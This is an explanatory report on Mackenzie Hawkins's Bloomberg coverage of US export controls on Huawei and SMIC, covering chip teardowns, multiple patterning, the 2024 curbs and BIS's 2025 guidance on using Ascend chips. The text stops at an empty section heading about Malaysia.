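# Mackenzie Hawkins's reporting on Huawei, SMIC and China's homegrown AI chips

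## Who Mackenzie Hawkins is and how the chip controls work

Mackenzie Hawkins is a journalist who has covered semiconductors and US policy towards China's technology industry for Bloomberg News. Part of that work concerns Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, and its Ascend AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. Huawei designs them, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corp. (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, makes most of them. Since 2019 the US government has used export controls, which are legal limits on what companies may sell abroad, to keep advanced chip technology from Huawei and later SMIC.

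Hawkins and Bloomberg colleagues have tracked how well those controls have worked. They examined, roughly in this order, whether SMIC can make advanced chips at all, whether anyone outside China is allowed to use them, and how many Huawei can produce.

### Career and methods

Bloomberg hired Hawkins, then a recent Yale graduate in ethics, politics and economics, to cover the bond market on its municipal finance team (Roush, 2022, *Bloomberg hires Hawkins to cover the bond market*). Hawkins had run the student newspaper at Yale and covered Congress as a Bloomberg intern in 2021. Hawkins then covered economic policy on Capitol Hill and in the Biden administration, according to Talking Biz News, a site that tracks business journalists. In March 2024 Hawkins joined the technology team to cover semiconductors and industrial policy, meaning government support for chosen industries (Roush, 2024,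 *Hawkins to cover semiconductors for Bloomberg*). Hawkins had already been writing about chips. Fortune, which republishes Bloomberg articles, carried a story on the US chip industry's hiring problems in August 2023 and one by Cagan Koc and Hawkins in early March 2024 on the American machinery used to make a Huawei phone processor. The Japan Times ran stories by Hawkins up to October 2025, covering Nvidia's sales to China, Taiwan's blacklisting of Huawei and Malaysia's use of Huawei chips.

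Most of the stories have joint bylines, so readers can rarely tell which reporter obtained which fact. The stories draw on a few kinds of evidence, which differ a good deal in what they can prove.

News of a policy before the government announces it usually comes from unnamed officials and industry sources. In February 2025, for instance, "people familiar with the matter" told Bloomberg that Trump officials had met Japanese and Dutch counterparts about stopping engineers from servicing chipmaking machines in China. Such sources can establish that a discussion took place, but the government may still change its plans. In November 2024, Hawkins reported that coming curbs on China stopped short of earlier proposals. Readers also have no way to judge an unnamed person's motives.

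Anonymous sources can contradict each other outright about what happens inside Chinese factories. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, an October 2023 paper by Gregory C. Allen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, includes an example. One industry source told CSIS that illegal diversion of US materials and spare parts to banned Chinese users was "rampant". Others called the rumours about diversion of complete machines entirely false and blamed third parties for the diverted parts, but no source on either side offered proof.

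Company filings are more reliable, because a listed company answers to regulators and shareholders for what it discloses. A filing can show that a company received a government order and what the order covered, but usually not why the government acted or who else received the same order. Companies also don't disclose everything outsiders want to know. When CSIS looked in 2023, SMIC had published no figures on how quickly output was growing at its most advanced factory.

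Another source of evidence is the teardown, a laboratory examination of a finished product. A specialist firm such as TechInsights opens a device, photographs the circuits under a microscope and compares their dimensions with those of known manufacturing processes. This gives strong evidence of who made a chip and by which process, but not of how many such chips exist, what they cost or how many failed during production. A teardown also can't show how the manufacturer got a part. Huawei's 2023 phone contained memory chips from SK Hynix of South Korea, which said that it had stopped dealing with Huawei and was investigating how Huawei had got them.

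### Policy by private letter

Hawkins's stories report on the controls without campaigning for or against them. Hawkins came closest to commenting on policy in a May 2025 post about the odd results of making China policy through private letters to companies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls within the US Commerce Department, can send a letter telling a particular company that it now needs a licence for certain sales. Officials call these "is-informed" letters. They are attractive because they take effect without the long process of writing a rule. In 2022 the department sent such letters to the chip designers Nvidia and AMD and to three makers of chipmaking equipment, and later turned the restrictions into general rules, according to *US Orders Halt on Chip Equipment Shipments to China's No. 2 Chipmaker*, a news report on a further round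 of letters in 2026.

The drawbacks were plain in the last week of May 2025, when BIS wrote to the leading suppliers of electronic design automation (EDA) software, which engineers use to design chips. On Wednesday, an investor asked the managers of Synopsys, one of those suppliers, about a reported letter. They said the company had not received one. Schnitger Corporation's *US government tells vendors to stop selling EDA in China* (2025) describes the exchange and the fall in all the suppliers' shares. The letter reached Synopsys on Thursday, and the company then suspended forecasts it had discussed with investors a day earlier. Its two-day share loss passed 10 percent, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Synopsys Suspends Guidance After US Notice on Export Curbs* (2025).

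Outsiders had to infer the policy from what recipients chose or were obliged to disclose. In *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025), the law firm Kirkland & Ellis relied on a filing by Cadence, a rival of Synopsys, to explain the new requirement to clients. Any deal in certain design software with a party in China, or with a Chinese military user anywhere, needed a licence. BIS withdrew the restriction in another letter on 2 July, which Synopsys (2025) announced the same day. Hawkins also covered the reversal, describing it as a sign that the US and China were carrying out a trade accord they had reached in London.

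So a control on a whole class of software lasted five weeks. The same uncertainty returned in April 2026, after the Commerce Department used letters to stop equipment shipments to Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, could not tell whether other American manufacturers had received letters or whether the ban covered other Hua Hong factories (FDD, 2026).

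### The chipmaking terms

Jason Oxman, who heads a trade association of technology companies, told a House subcommittee that there are two main types of chips: logic chips, which calculate, and memory chips, which store data. An AI accelerator needs both. Oxman (2026) also cited a story by Hawkins and Gao Yuan as evidence that Huawei was seeking AI chip customers abroad.

Chips are made on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon on which machines build circuits layer by layer. The factory, or fab, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. A phone processor is typically one die, while an accelerator may contain several, packed alongside memory.

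A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, labelled in nanometres (nm). The label no longer matches the size of any particular feature of the chip, but 7nm circuits are denser than 14nm ones, and they are usually faster and use less power. Industry sources told CSIS that a chipmaker can sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of its equipment when moving between nodes at 14nm and above and those at 10nm and below, an overlap that became very important for the controls.

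Lithography uses light to print a chip's circuit pattern. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older kind, use a wavelength of 193nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5nm and can print much finer lines in one exposure. A chipmaker without EUV can still reach 7nm by printing a layer in several passes, each aligned with the last, but this takes more time and creates more chances for error. The Taiwanese company TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, mass-produced 7nm chips this way by 2018. Only ASML, a Dutch company, supplies complete EUV machines, and the Dutch government has kept them out of China.

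Yield is the share of dies that work. A fab pays for the whole wafer even if some dies fail, so a lower yield raises the cost of each working die. CSIS used round figures of $10,000 for a 7nm wafer and 550 phone chips per wafer. If every die works, each costs about $18; if half fail, the working ones cost about $36 and the fab ships half as many. The same number of defects can ruin a larger share of the dies when the dies are large. Suppose a wafer has 30 scattered defects. With 550 small dies, the fab loses at most about one in eighteen, but with 60 large ones it could lose half. AI chips are large, which is one reason their makers tend to adopt a new node about two years after phone makers do.

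High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies placed next to the processor. AI models move huge amounts of data between memory and processor, so a fast processor with slow memory is idle much of the time. A shortage of HBM can therefore limit accelerator production even when a fab has plenty of good logic dies.

### The controls from 2019 to 2022

In May 2019 the US government put Huawei on the Entity List, which bars anyone from sending controlled goods to the listed foreign organisations without a licence. The government's stated reason was that Huawei had sold technology to Iran in breach of US sanctions and had obstructed the investigation. A broader worry about Huawei's 5G network equipment also motivated the decision.

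The listing had two gaps. American companies such as Intel and Qualcomm made many of their chips outside the United States, where the rules did not then apply, and kept selling them to Huawei. Huawei was also replacing American chips with its own designs, which it hired foundries outside China, chiefly TSMC, to make. Wilbur Ross, then Commerce Secretary, noted that this effort was "still dependent on U.S. technologies". Huawei's engineers used American design software, and the foundries used American machines.

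Washington used that dependence through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad if their makers used certain US technology, software or equipment. A chip that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan for a Chinese customer can therefore require a US licence. In May 2020 the Commerce Department revised the rule to cover chips designed by Huawei and its design subsidiary HiSilicon, which cut Huawei off from TSMC. Huawei could still buy other companies' foreign-made chips, and did so in bulk, until August, when the department extended the rule to all chips made with US technology.

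Huawei suffered serious damage once its chip stockpile ran down. Its revenue fell 28.5 percent between 2020 and 2021, according to CSIS. It sold 240 million phones in 2019, and in early 2023 it hoped to sell 30 million. It had also sold Honor, the larger part of its consumer phone business, and saved its remaining chips for network equipment and premium phones.

Huawei now needed a manufacturer inside China, and the US government put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020. But officials would presumptively refuse licences only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm and below. Fabs reuse nearly all their machines from one node to the next, so very little equipment except EUV qualified. Applicants pointed this out, and officials often approved the sale. CSIS cites a Reuters count showing that the Commerce Department approved 188 licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers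 between November 2020 and April 2021. According to CSIS's sources, approvals for SMIC's most advanced sites largely stopped only after August 2021.

The rules of 7 October 2022 applied to all of China. They restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's best, and of the tools China might use to make substitutes. Suppliers could not sell a narrow set of machines for depositing thin films to any Chinese buyer. Most other equipment was restricted according to its use. A supplier could not sell anything it knew would help make logic chips at 16nm or below, or sell to a chip factory without knowing which nodes it ran. The rules also barred Americans from helping such factories, which cut off maintenance and advice as well as machines.

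A test based on what the seller knows works only if the buyer is honest. Analysts at the consultancy SemiAnalysis alleged that SMIC was buying tools for 28nm production and using them for 7nm, though their published case relied partly on rumour. A less disputed weakness was that other countries had not yet joined in. Japan's controls took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones that September. In the meantime, China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5.0 billion in the same months of 2023, with most of the equipment coming from Japan and the Netherlands.

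Washington has kept expanding the controls. It extended them to HBM in December 2024, as investingLive's *The OpenAI report today hit chipmakers hard and now there is this* (2026) notes. In May 2025, BIS warned that even using an Ascend chip could break a US rule called General Prohibition 10.

### What "working" could mean

American officials have wanted different things from these rules at different times. The most demanding aim was to stop or even reverse China's progress. SMIC's listing was supposed to keep it from going beyond 10nm. The October 2022 rules were meant to push Chinese logic chips back to the level before 14nm by denying fabs parts and service. By this standard, even one mass-produced 7nm chip means the controls failed, and Huawei put one on sale in its Mate 60 Pro phone in August 2023. Allen cautioned that missing some of their aims does not make the controls "strategically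 useless". The controls did set back YMTC, a Chinese memory chip maker, which had to give up plans for its most advanced product, at least temporarily.

A more modest aim of the controls is to slow China down. Whether they have done so is harder to judge, because nobody can observe how fast SMIC would have moved without them. FDD attributes the lag in China's chipmaking to the controls, but they can only be part of the explanation, because SMIC was well behind before its own listing. It first offered 14nm production in 2019, a year after TSMC had reached 7nm in volume. The controls may also have sped China up. After 2018 Beijing came to treat self-sufficiency in chips as a matter of national security, and it has put more than $100 billion into the industry. The case for a real delay is strongest for EUV, since SMIC was planning to develop a process around machines that ASML was ready to ship.

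The controls could also succeed by limiting volume, so that China can make a few thousand good accelerators rather than millions. Low yields, slow lithography and scarce HBM all limit output. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, says the controls have kept the best machines out of China, but argues that older lithography tools have let Chinese chipmakers expand much faster than US policymakers expected. Teardowns can't show how many chips China makes. That requires production estimates, which rest on much weaker evidence.

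Finally, the aim of the controls may be to keep the United States ahead, however advanced China's chips become. Gina Raimondo, Commerce Secretary under Biden, judged Huawei's 7nm chip this way. Although the attempt to hold SMIC above 10nm had failed, she called the chip "years behind what we have", as Hawkins, Alicia Diaz and others reported in a story that Fortune republished.

The American lead in computing power also depends on what American companies sell to China. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) estimates that this change could allow exports of up to one million chips to China. Betz reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper family, which includes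 the H200, in one quarter and then stopped shipping them. Sales on that scale can narrow the gap in computing power even if SMIC doesn't improve.

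## From the 2023 phone chip to SMIC's newest process

### The Mate 60 Pro

Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro in August 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China. Huawei does not disclose the details of its chip technology, so Bloomberg News had TechInsights take a phone apart. The laboratory identified the processor as the Kirin 9000s, made by SMIC. It was the first chip to use SMIC's most advanced 7nm technology, according to OODA Loop's *Huawei Teardown Shows Chip Breakthrough in Blow to US Sanctions* (2023), a summary of the Bloomberg story.

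Washington had hoped to stop China's chipmaking generations before 7nm, as Hawkins and Diaz (2024) explained in *Huawei's 7-nanometer chip breakthrough is 'years behind what we have'*. Officials cared less about the phone than about the factory that made its chip, because a factory that can make 7nm phone processors can make AI accelerators on the same process.

The chip also raised the question of whether SMIC had violated US export controls. Huawei and SMIC were both on the Entity List, and the foreign direct product rule covered chips that a foreign fab made for Huawei with US equipment. The Commerce Department opened an investigation into what it called the "purported" 7nm chip, and Alan Estevez, the under secretary responsible for export controls, said SMIC had "potentially" broken US law.

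### American machines in a Chinese chip

Koc and Hawkins (March 2024) reported in *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor* that SMIC had made the chip with equipment from two California companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research. Bloomberg had reported in October 2023 that SMIC also used ASML's lithography machines. Lithography only prints a pattern. Other machines deposit the thin films that make up each layer and etch the pattern into them, and the two American companies are among the main suppliers of these machines.

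The story relied on unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. SMIC, Huawei and Lam did not respond to requests for comment, and Applied Materials and BIS declined to comment. Some of the sources said SMIC had obtained the American machines before the United States banned such sales in October 2022, so the story gave no reason to think that Applied Materials or Lam had broken the rules.

The controls had not prevented the chip, partly because a ban on sales does not affect machines that a fab has already installed. But SMIC's best product still depended on foreign equipment five years into a national campaign for self-sufficiency. Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment had a narrower and less sophisticated range than their American rivals, and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's leading developer of lithography systems, was several generations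 behind ASML.

Installed machines also need maintenance and spare parts, which gave Washington some remaining leverage. American suppliers had pulled staff out of China after the October 2022 rules. But Dutch and Japanese engineers could still service many machines there, which annoyed the American companies and left much of the leverage with allied governments.

Koc and Hawkins did not establish how many production steps needed American machines, or whether SMIC could have used Chinese ones at a higher cost. Their evidence is also about a chip from 2023, and China has had years since then to find substitutes.

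### The response in Washington and Taipei

Raimondo said the chip was "years behind what we have" in a *60 Minutes* interview in April 2024. Asia Financial reported that she also said the chip's inferiority showed that the controls were working. That is a weak inference, because SMIC was already behind before the controls began.

The next month the Commerce Department revoked licences that had let Qualcomm and Intel sell Huawei chips for phones and laptops. The Financial Times reported this first. Hawkins and Wasson (2024), in *Huawei's licenses to buy chips from Qualcomm and Intel revoked*, relied partly on unnamed sources, but Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, confirmed the decision to them on the record. Clarke, in *Intel, Qualcomm confirm immediate US ban on chip sales to Huawei*, reports that both companies then confirmed it in securities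 filings.

The commercial effect was small. Qualcomm could sell Huawei only chips for older 4G connections, and had already said that this business would soon shrink to nothing. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, pointed out that Huawei shipped about five million computers a year, or 2 percent of the market, so Intel had little to lose either. McCaul called the move key to keeping China from advanced AI, although the licences covered phone and laptop chips. The decision limited what Huawei could buy from American companies but not what SMIC could make, and if anything it gave Huawei another reason to rely on Chinese suppliers.

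U.S. officials spent much of 2024 on a broader package of curbs on Chinese chipmaking. In late November, Hawkins (2024) reported in *U.S. preps China chip curbs that stop short of early proposals* that they had scaled it back. They had considered sanctioning six of Huawei's suppliers and knew of at least six more, but now planned to list only some of them. The most notable omission was ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which was trying to develop memory for AI chips. The draft list included two SMIC factories, but most of the hundred-plus other entries were Chinese companies that make chipmaking equipment, rather than fabs.

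American toolmakers had lobbied for this outcome, arguing that if Washington alone cut off important Chinese customers, Tokyo Electron of Japan and ASML of the Netherlands would take the business. That summer, US officials had threatened to use the foreign direct product rule to control the Japanese and Dutch companies' sales directly, hoping the two governments would impose their own curbs. With a change of US president approaching, neither government showed much interest, and the draft exempted both countries.

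Hawkins's sources warned that nothing was final, but the main points matched when the department published the rules five days later. The government listed 140 entities, spared CXMT, exempted Japan and the Netherlands, and restricted high-bandwidth memory along with two dozen types of equipment, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Stars and Stripes (2024). CSIS nonetheless called the package a "bombshell" in *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. The two descriptions are compatible because Hawkins was comparing the rules with earlier drafts, while CSIS was comparing them with existing law.

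In June 2025, Taiwan added 601 entities, including Huawei and SMIC, to its export blacklist, AFP's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei, SMIC to export blacklist* (2025) reported. Taiwanese companies need approval to ship strategic high-tech goods to organisations on the list. Hawkins contributed to Bloomberg's coverage. According to the version in The Japan Times, it was the first time Taipei had used the list against major Chinese companies, and President Lai Ching-te had promised in April to address American concerns about export controls.

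The listing probably mattered more as a political signal than as a new obstacle. TrendForce's *Taiwan Adds Huawei and SMIC to Export Control List* (2025) reports that TSMC had stopped making Huawei's chips in 2020, and that other Taiwanese technology companies had also pulled back and expected little effect.

### Printing one layer in several passes

None of these measures changed SMIC's basic technical problem, its lack of EUV machines. Engineers measure how finely a machine can print by pitch, the distance from one line to the next. A DUV machine can print a pitch of about 80nm in one exposure, which is too coarse for the densest layers of a 7nm chip.

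SMIC gets around the limit with multiple patterning. In the simplest version, the machine prints every other line, the fab etches those lines, and the machine prints the rest in the gaps. Two passes bring the pitch down to about 40nm and four to about 20nm, if each pass lines up with the ones before it.

Another version, self-aligned quadruple patterning, starts with one exposure. The fab coats the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then removes the line itself, leaving two finer lines in its place. Repeating these steps leaves four. Huawei has filed patents on this method, according to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026). The method avoids some of the alignment errors but needs many extra rounds of deposition and etching, so a chipmaker without EUV has an even greater need for good deposition and etching tools. SMIC had used American machines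 for these steps.

Extra passes raise costs by tying up expensive machines, and the errors from each pass compound. Suppose a chip has ten critical layers and each pass succeeds on 99 percent of the dies. With one pass per layer, about 90 percent of the dies survive (0.99 to the power of 10). With four passes per layer, the figure falls to about 67 percent (0.99 to the power of 40).

Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, thought this would stop SMIC from making anything beyond 7nm in commercial volume. "The yield is going to kill you," he told Bloomberg in January 2024. Wennink knew the technology well, but his company sells the alternative.

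Later that year, *China's chip advances stall as U.S. curbs hit Huawei AI Product* (Gao and Wu, 2024) cited similar evidence from inside China. A source said poor yields and unreliable production were plaguing SMIC's 7nm lines. On at least one trial line, engineers had to replace Chinese equipment with foreign machines to get reasonable output. Other sources said Huawei was designing its next two Ascend processors around 7nm and would not move beyond 7nm until at least 2026.

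### What the later teardowns found

The first check on that forecast came within weeks. In December 2024, TechInsights opened a Mate 70 Pro Plus, Huawei's new flagship phone, which had been rumoured to have a 5nm processor. It found the Kirin 9020, which SMIC had made with N+2, the same 7nm-class process it had used the year before. Savov and Wu (2024) reported the finding in *Huawei's new Mate 70 phone shows its chip advances are stalling*.

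Huawei had rearranged the circuits to improve speed and efficiency, and the die was 15 percent larger. Alexandra Noguera, a circuit analyst at TechInsights, expected the chip to outperform its predecessor. But she said it would be "slower, burn more power, and have lower yield" than a design on the 7nm process that TSMC ran with EUV in 2019.

In December 2025, TechInsights examined the Kirin 9030 from the Mate 80 Pro Max and said it was made with China's most advanced chip manufacturing so far. The firm credited SMIC with "incremental but meaningful scaling", according to Bloomberg Law's *China's Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025). SMIC had published no plan identifying its next process, and observers had guessed at 5nm, 6nm or an improved N+2. *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* explains that TechInsights identified a new process, N+3, by measuring the chip's features.

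N+3 is a denser extension of SMIC's 7nm technology. Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights, quoted by Tom's Hardware, wrote that it remains "substantially less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. He also expected serious yield problems, because SMIC was using DUV multiple patterning to print very closely spaced metal wires. He inferred this from the chip's geometry, since a teardown can't measure yield.

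SemiAnalysis chose the same processor for its teardown laboratory's first project in 2026. It measured a pitch of 32.5nm for the finest wires, according to *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026). Two DUV passes would not be enough to make wires this closely spaced. The spacing is tighter than on Intel's leading process, 18A, but N+3's transistor density is 38 percent lower because density also depends on the transistors and on how compactly designers can arrange them.

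Huawei used the extra density to fit another processor core, more graphics and AI cores and larger caches (small stores of fast memory) into the same area. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) nevertheless reports that a "significant efficiency gap" with foreign chips remained. Efficiency matters a good deal for AI because data centre operators pay to power and cool thousands of chips at once.

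The forecast from Gao and Wu's sources was fairly accurate, if N+3 counts as a 7nm process. Their broader suggestion that sanctions had stopped Chinese chipmaking from advancing proved wrong, since SMIC achieved a real improvement in density a year later without EUV.

A process that works for phone processors may not work for Ascend chips. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights argued that N+3 was good enough for a production-quality phone chip but would not be viable for data-centre AI chips. The process is new and the dies are much larger, so too few would work. This is a prediction about yield, and SMIC could prove it wrong as its engineers gain experience.

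### A second Chinese source of 7nm chips

SMIC may not remain China's only 7nm manufacturer. In 2025, Huali, a Hua Hong subsidiary, began developing a 7nm process at Fab 6, a plant in Shanghai, and aimed for several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Huawei planned to move part of its AI chip production there from SMIC. These details come from a Reuters report summarised in TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China No.2 Foundry* (2026).

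Huali's partner in this work was SiCarrier, a Huawei-backed toolmaker that evidently stayed in business after the United States blacklisted it in December 2024.

In April 2026, the Commerce Department tried to act before the new lines reached volume. It sent letters, which Reuters was also the first to report, to Lam, Applied Materials and KLA, an American maker of inspection equipment. The letters covered Fab 6 and a second site that was apparently still under construction. Stopping machines before a fab installs them avoids the timing problem that Koc and Hawkins had exposed at SMIC, but Reuters noted that Hua Hong might find replacements from Chinese or other foreign suppliers.

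Sources differed on whether Hua Hong could produce 7nm chips. TrendForce described SMIC as still the only Chinese company able to do so, while FDD's *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026) cited a Reuters report from March that Hua Hong had developed the capacity. The accounts may differ because Hua Hong had a working process but not yet a production line.

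### LogicFolding and the chip "free of" American parts

Huawei is responding to the lack of EUV by relying less on shrinking circuits. In May 2026 its semiconductor chief, He Tingbo, announced a design method called LogicFolding and said it would let Huawei make 1.4nm chips by 2031. TSMC plans to mass-produce that generation in 2028. SMIC's shares rose more than 18 percent on the day of the announcement. Bloomberg, in a report republished by Fortune, said Huawei and SMIC were about five years behind TSMC and that it was unclear whether such an unconventional approach could produce cutting-edge chips.

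The idea is to stack circuits that would normally sit side by side, so that short vertical connections replace long horizontal wires. A wire's resistance and the charge it stores both grow with its length, so halving the length of a plain wire cuts its delay to about a quarter. Huawei calls the principle the Tau Scaling Law, after the Greek letter that engineers use for such delays.

The first product was the Kirin 9050 Pro, which Huawei launched in a folding phone on 7 September 2026. The company said that transistor density had risen 55 percent at the same process node and that the AI part of the chip used 66 percent less power (Li 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*).

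Geekerwan, a Chinese technology channel, soon had a laboratory slice open the Kirin 9050 Pro and found two dies bonded face to face with copper, as Bùi described in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*. The channel attributed the computing die to N+3 and the other, which holds mainly cache and input/output circuits, to the older N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. The analysis firm Kurnal Insights photographed the dies and measured each at about 121 square millimetres, almost the same area as an entire earlier Kirin chip, according to 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026).

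Huawei's "equivalent" density rose from about 155 million transistors per square millimetre to about 238 million. If Huawei counted the transistors on both dies but the area of only one, the average is about 119 million per square millimetre of silicon, lower than before. Stacking can raise performance without EUV, but it does not relieve a shortage of manufacturing capacity, because SMIC has to make roughly twice as much silicon for each processor.

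Huawei also said that the new chip contained no US-made components (Amir, 2026). It had already said in 2019 that its phones had no American parts. Neither Geekerwan's teardown nor Kurnal's photographs tested the new claim, and TechInsights does not appear to have published an analysis of the chip.

A teardown could test only part of it anyway. A laboratory can often identify who made a component, but not whose machines etched it or whose software the designers used. Whether the foreign direct product rule applies depends on those machines and that software, and US officials presume that Ascend chips are designed or made with American technology. The Kirin 9000s might have met Huawei's standard too, since SMIC made it in China, though with machines from Applied Materials and Lam.

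## The May 2025 warning against using Ascend chips anywhere

Until 2025 the controls mostly limited what companies could sell to Huawei or make for it. On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department said it was issuing guidance to make clear that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world violates US export controls". On that wording, a data centre could break American law by using the chips, even if it had never dealt with an American company.

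Bloomberg reported the announcement the same day. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip 'Anywhere' Breaks Its Rules* (2025) carries no byline, and The Japan Times does not list it among Hawkins's stories, so this report credits the story to Bloomberg rather than Hawkins. Hawkins's byline is on a story from the following week about Malaysia, where a government official had just announced a large Ascend project.

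### Two versions of a press release

The department soon changed its wording. The revised release, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), is still dated 13 May but now describes the guidance as "alerting industry to the risks" of using advanced Chinese chips, "including specific Huawei Ascend chips". The revision removed the words "anywhere in the world" and the flat statement that using the chips is a violation.

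*BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), a client note from the law firm Akin Gump, dates the new version to 16 May. Bloomberg reported the change in an article that The Japan Times carried, and later wrote that the department had removed the global language "during a spat with Beijing". China had objected publicly on 15 May, a day before the revision. The timing makes it plausible that the department was trying to calm the dispute, but doesn't prove it.

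The revised press release hardly changed the legal position, because BIS left in place the guidance itself, which is still addressed to companies "in the United States and abroad". According to the guidance, Huawei's chips were "likely" developed or produced in violation of US controls, and using them "risks" a further violation. The first release had presented a probable violation as fact, and the second corrected this to match the guidance.

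### How the guidance gets from the factory to the user

BIS's three-page *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) argues in several steps, each of which depends on the one before.

US regulations put the most powerful AI chips in a category called 3A090, defined by technical performance. The May 2025 guidance covers any chip in that category from a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. Its non-exhaustive list of examples includes the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D.

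BIS then presumes that the designers of such chips used American software or technology, or that the factory used equipment derived from it. Either would bring the chips under the foreign direct product rule. Evidence that SMIC used American machines to make an earlier Huawei phone chip makes this presumption reasonable, but doesn't prove it true of every Ascend model.

If US rules cover the chips, Huawei and its manufacturer probably needed licences to make them. Sending the design files to the factory and sending the finished chips back to Huawei would each require one, even within China. The involvement of certain companies on the Entity List could create a further requirement. BIS concludes in the guidance that, unless it granted permission, design or production "likely involved one or more violations". BIS issues these licences, so it should know whether Huawei has any, but the guidance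 does not say that Huawei has none.

General Prohibition 10 works rather like a law against handling stolen goods. Once someone has violated the export rules in connection with an item such as a chip, other people may not buy, sell, finance, store, transport, use or service it if they know about the violation, even if they had nothing to do with making it.

Liability also depends on what the new owner knows. Few data centre operators could have found out which machines etched an Ascend chip or what licences its maker held. But Peter Lichtenbaum, a partner at the law firm Covington & Burling who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, explains in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025) that the regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability. By publishing its view that a violation was highly probable, he writes, BIS "effectively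 ensured" that the knowledge requirement would be met. A company that uses one of the chips and can't show that BIS authorised the chip's production may then be liable.

Under the guidance, users can protect themselves by asking their supplier, before they do anything with the chips, to confirm that BIS authorised both the transfer of the production technology to the factory and the transfer of the chips out of it. Most buyers would have to ask Huawei to show that it had US permission to make its own chips. Penalties for violations include prison, fines and the loss of export privileges. Losing export privileges could be the most frightening penalty for a foreign company that also needs Nvidia chips or American software.

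The one exception is that BIS will not pursue anyone who obtains a chip solely for technical analysis, including destructive testing, so laboratories can still take Ascend chips apart to see how they were made.

A chip's legal status depends on who made it and when, so the presumption also doesn't cover the original Ascend 910, despite its similar name. Huawei bought that chip legally from TSMC in 2019 and 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. issues worldwide crackdown on using Huawei Ascend chips*.

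### What export lawyers made of it

Kevin Wolf, an export control lawyer at Akin Gump, told the Financial Times that the guidance was "not a new control" but public confirmation of an existing interpretation. Under that interpretation, anyone in any country would already break the rules merely by using an advanced Huawei chip. Firstpost repeated the remark.

Even on Wolf's reading, publishing the guidance had a practical effect. A foreign company using a 910B in April 2025 could plausibly say it had no idea how Huawei had obtained the chip, but by June that was much harder. In *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, Crowell & Moring told clients that the guidance amounted to a prohibition for Americans and non-Americans alike. The firm also said that the existing licence exceptions for advanced chips would not help, because General Prohibition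 10 requires a separate waiver.

Lichtenbaum also saw a fairly recent precedent. For years BIS had mainly applied the prohibition to companies that reported their own illegal exports, which had to leave the goods alone until BIS gave them a waiver. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, BIS used the prohibition differently, publishing a list of aircraft that had apparently flown into Russia or Belarus in violation of US rules. The list put the whole aviation industry on notice that servicing those aircraft was illegal. Lichtenbaum compares this to an "is-informed" letter addressed to everybody.

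The Ascend guidance follows the same logic as the aircraft list, but with weaker information. It covers an entire class of products because of an inference about how companies probably made them, whereas the list identified individual planes that had made specific flights.

Lichtenbaum's main doubt is about how broadly BIS would interpret "use" and the other verbs in the prohibition. Officials told industry groups in meetings that most activities connected with a covered chip would raise an issue. Under that reading, a company that exported a part would risk a violation if someone else built the part into a server containing an Ascend chip. A software company would be "servicing" the chip if it updated a program that supported the chip's use. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis for this unclear, since the supplier of a cable or a power unit has arguably done nothing to the chip itself. If BIS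 meant to keep the broad reading, Lichtenbaum wanted the agency to publish and explain it in an official document.

The two lawyers' views are compatible because they address different cases. Wolf was describing someone who runs an Ascend chip, which the text of the prohibition plainly covers if the earlier steps hold. Lichtenbaum's objection concerns companies one or two steps removed from the user. These companies' legal position matters a great deal commercially, because a data centre needs networking equipment, maintenance and software from many suppliers, some of which will be American.

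### Malaysia's announcement and retraction

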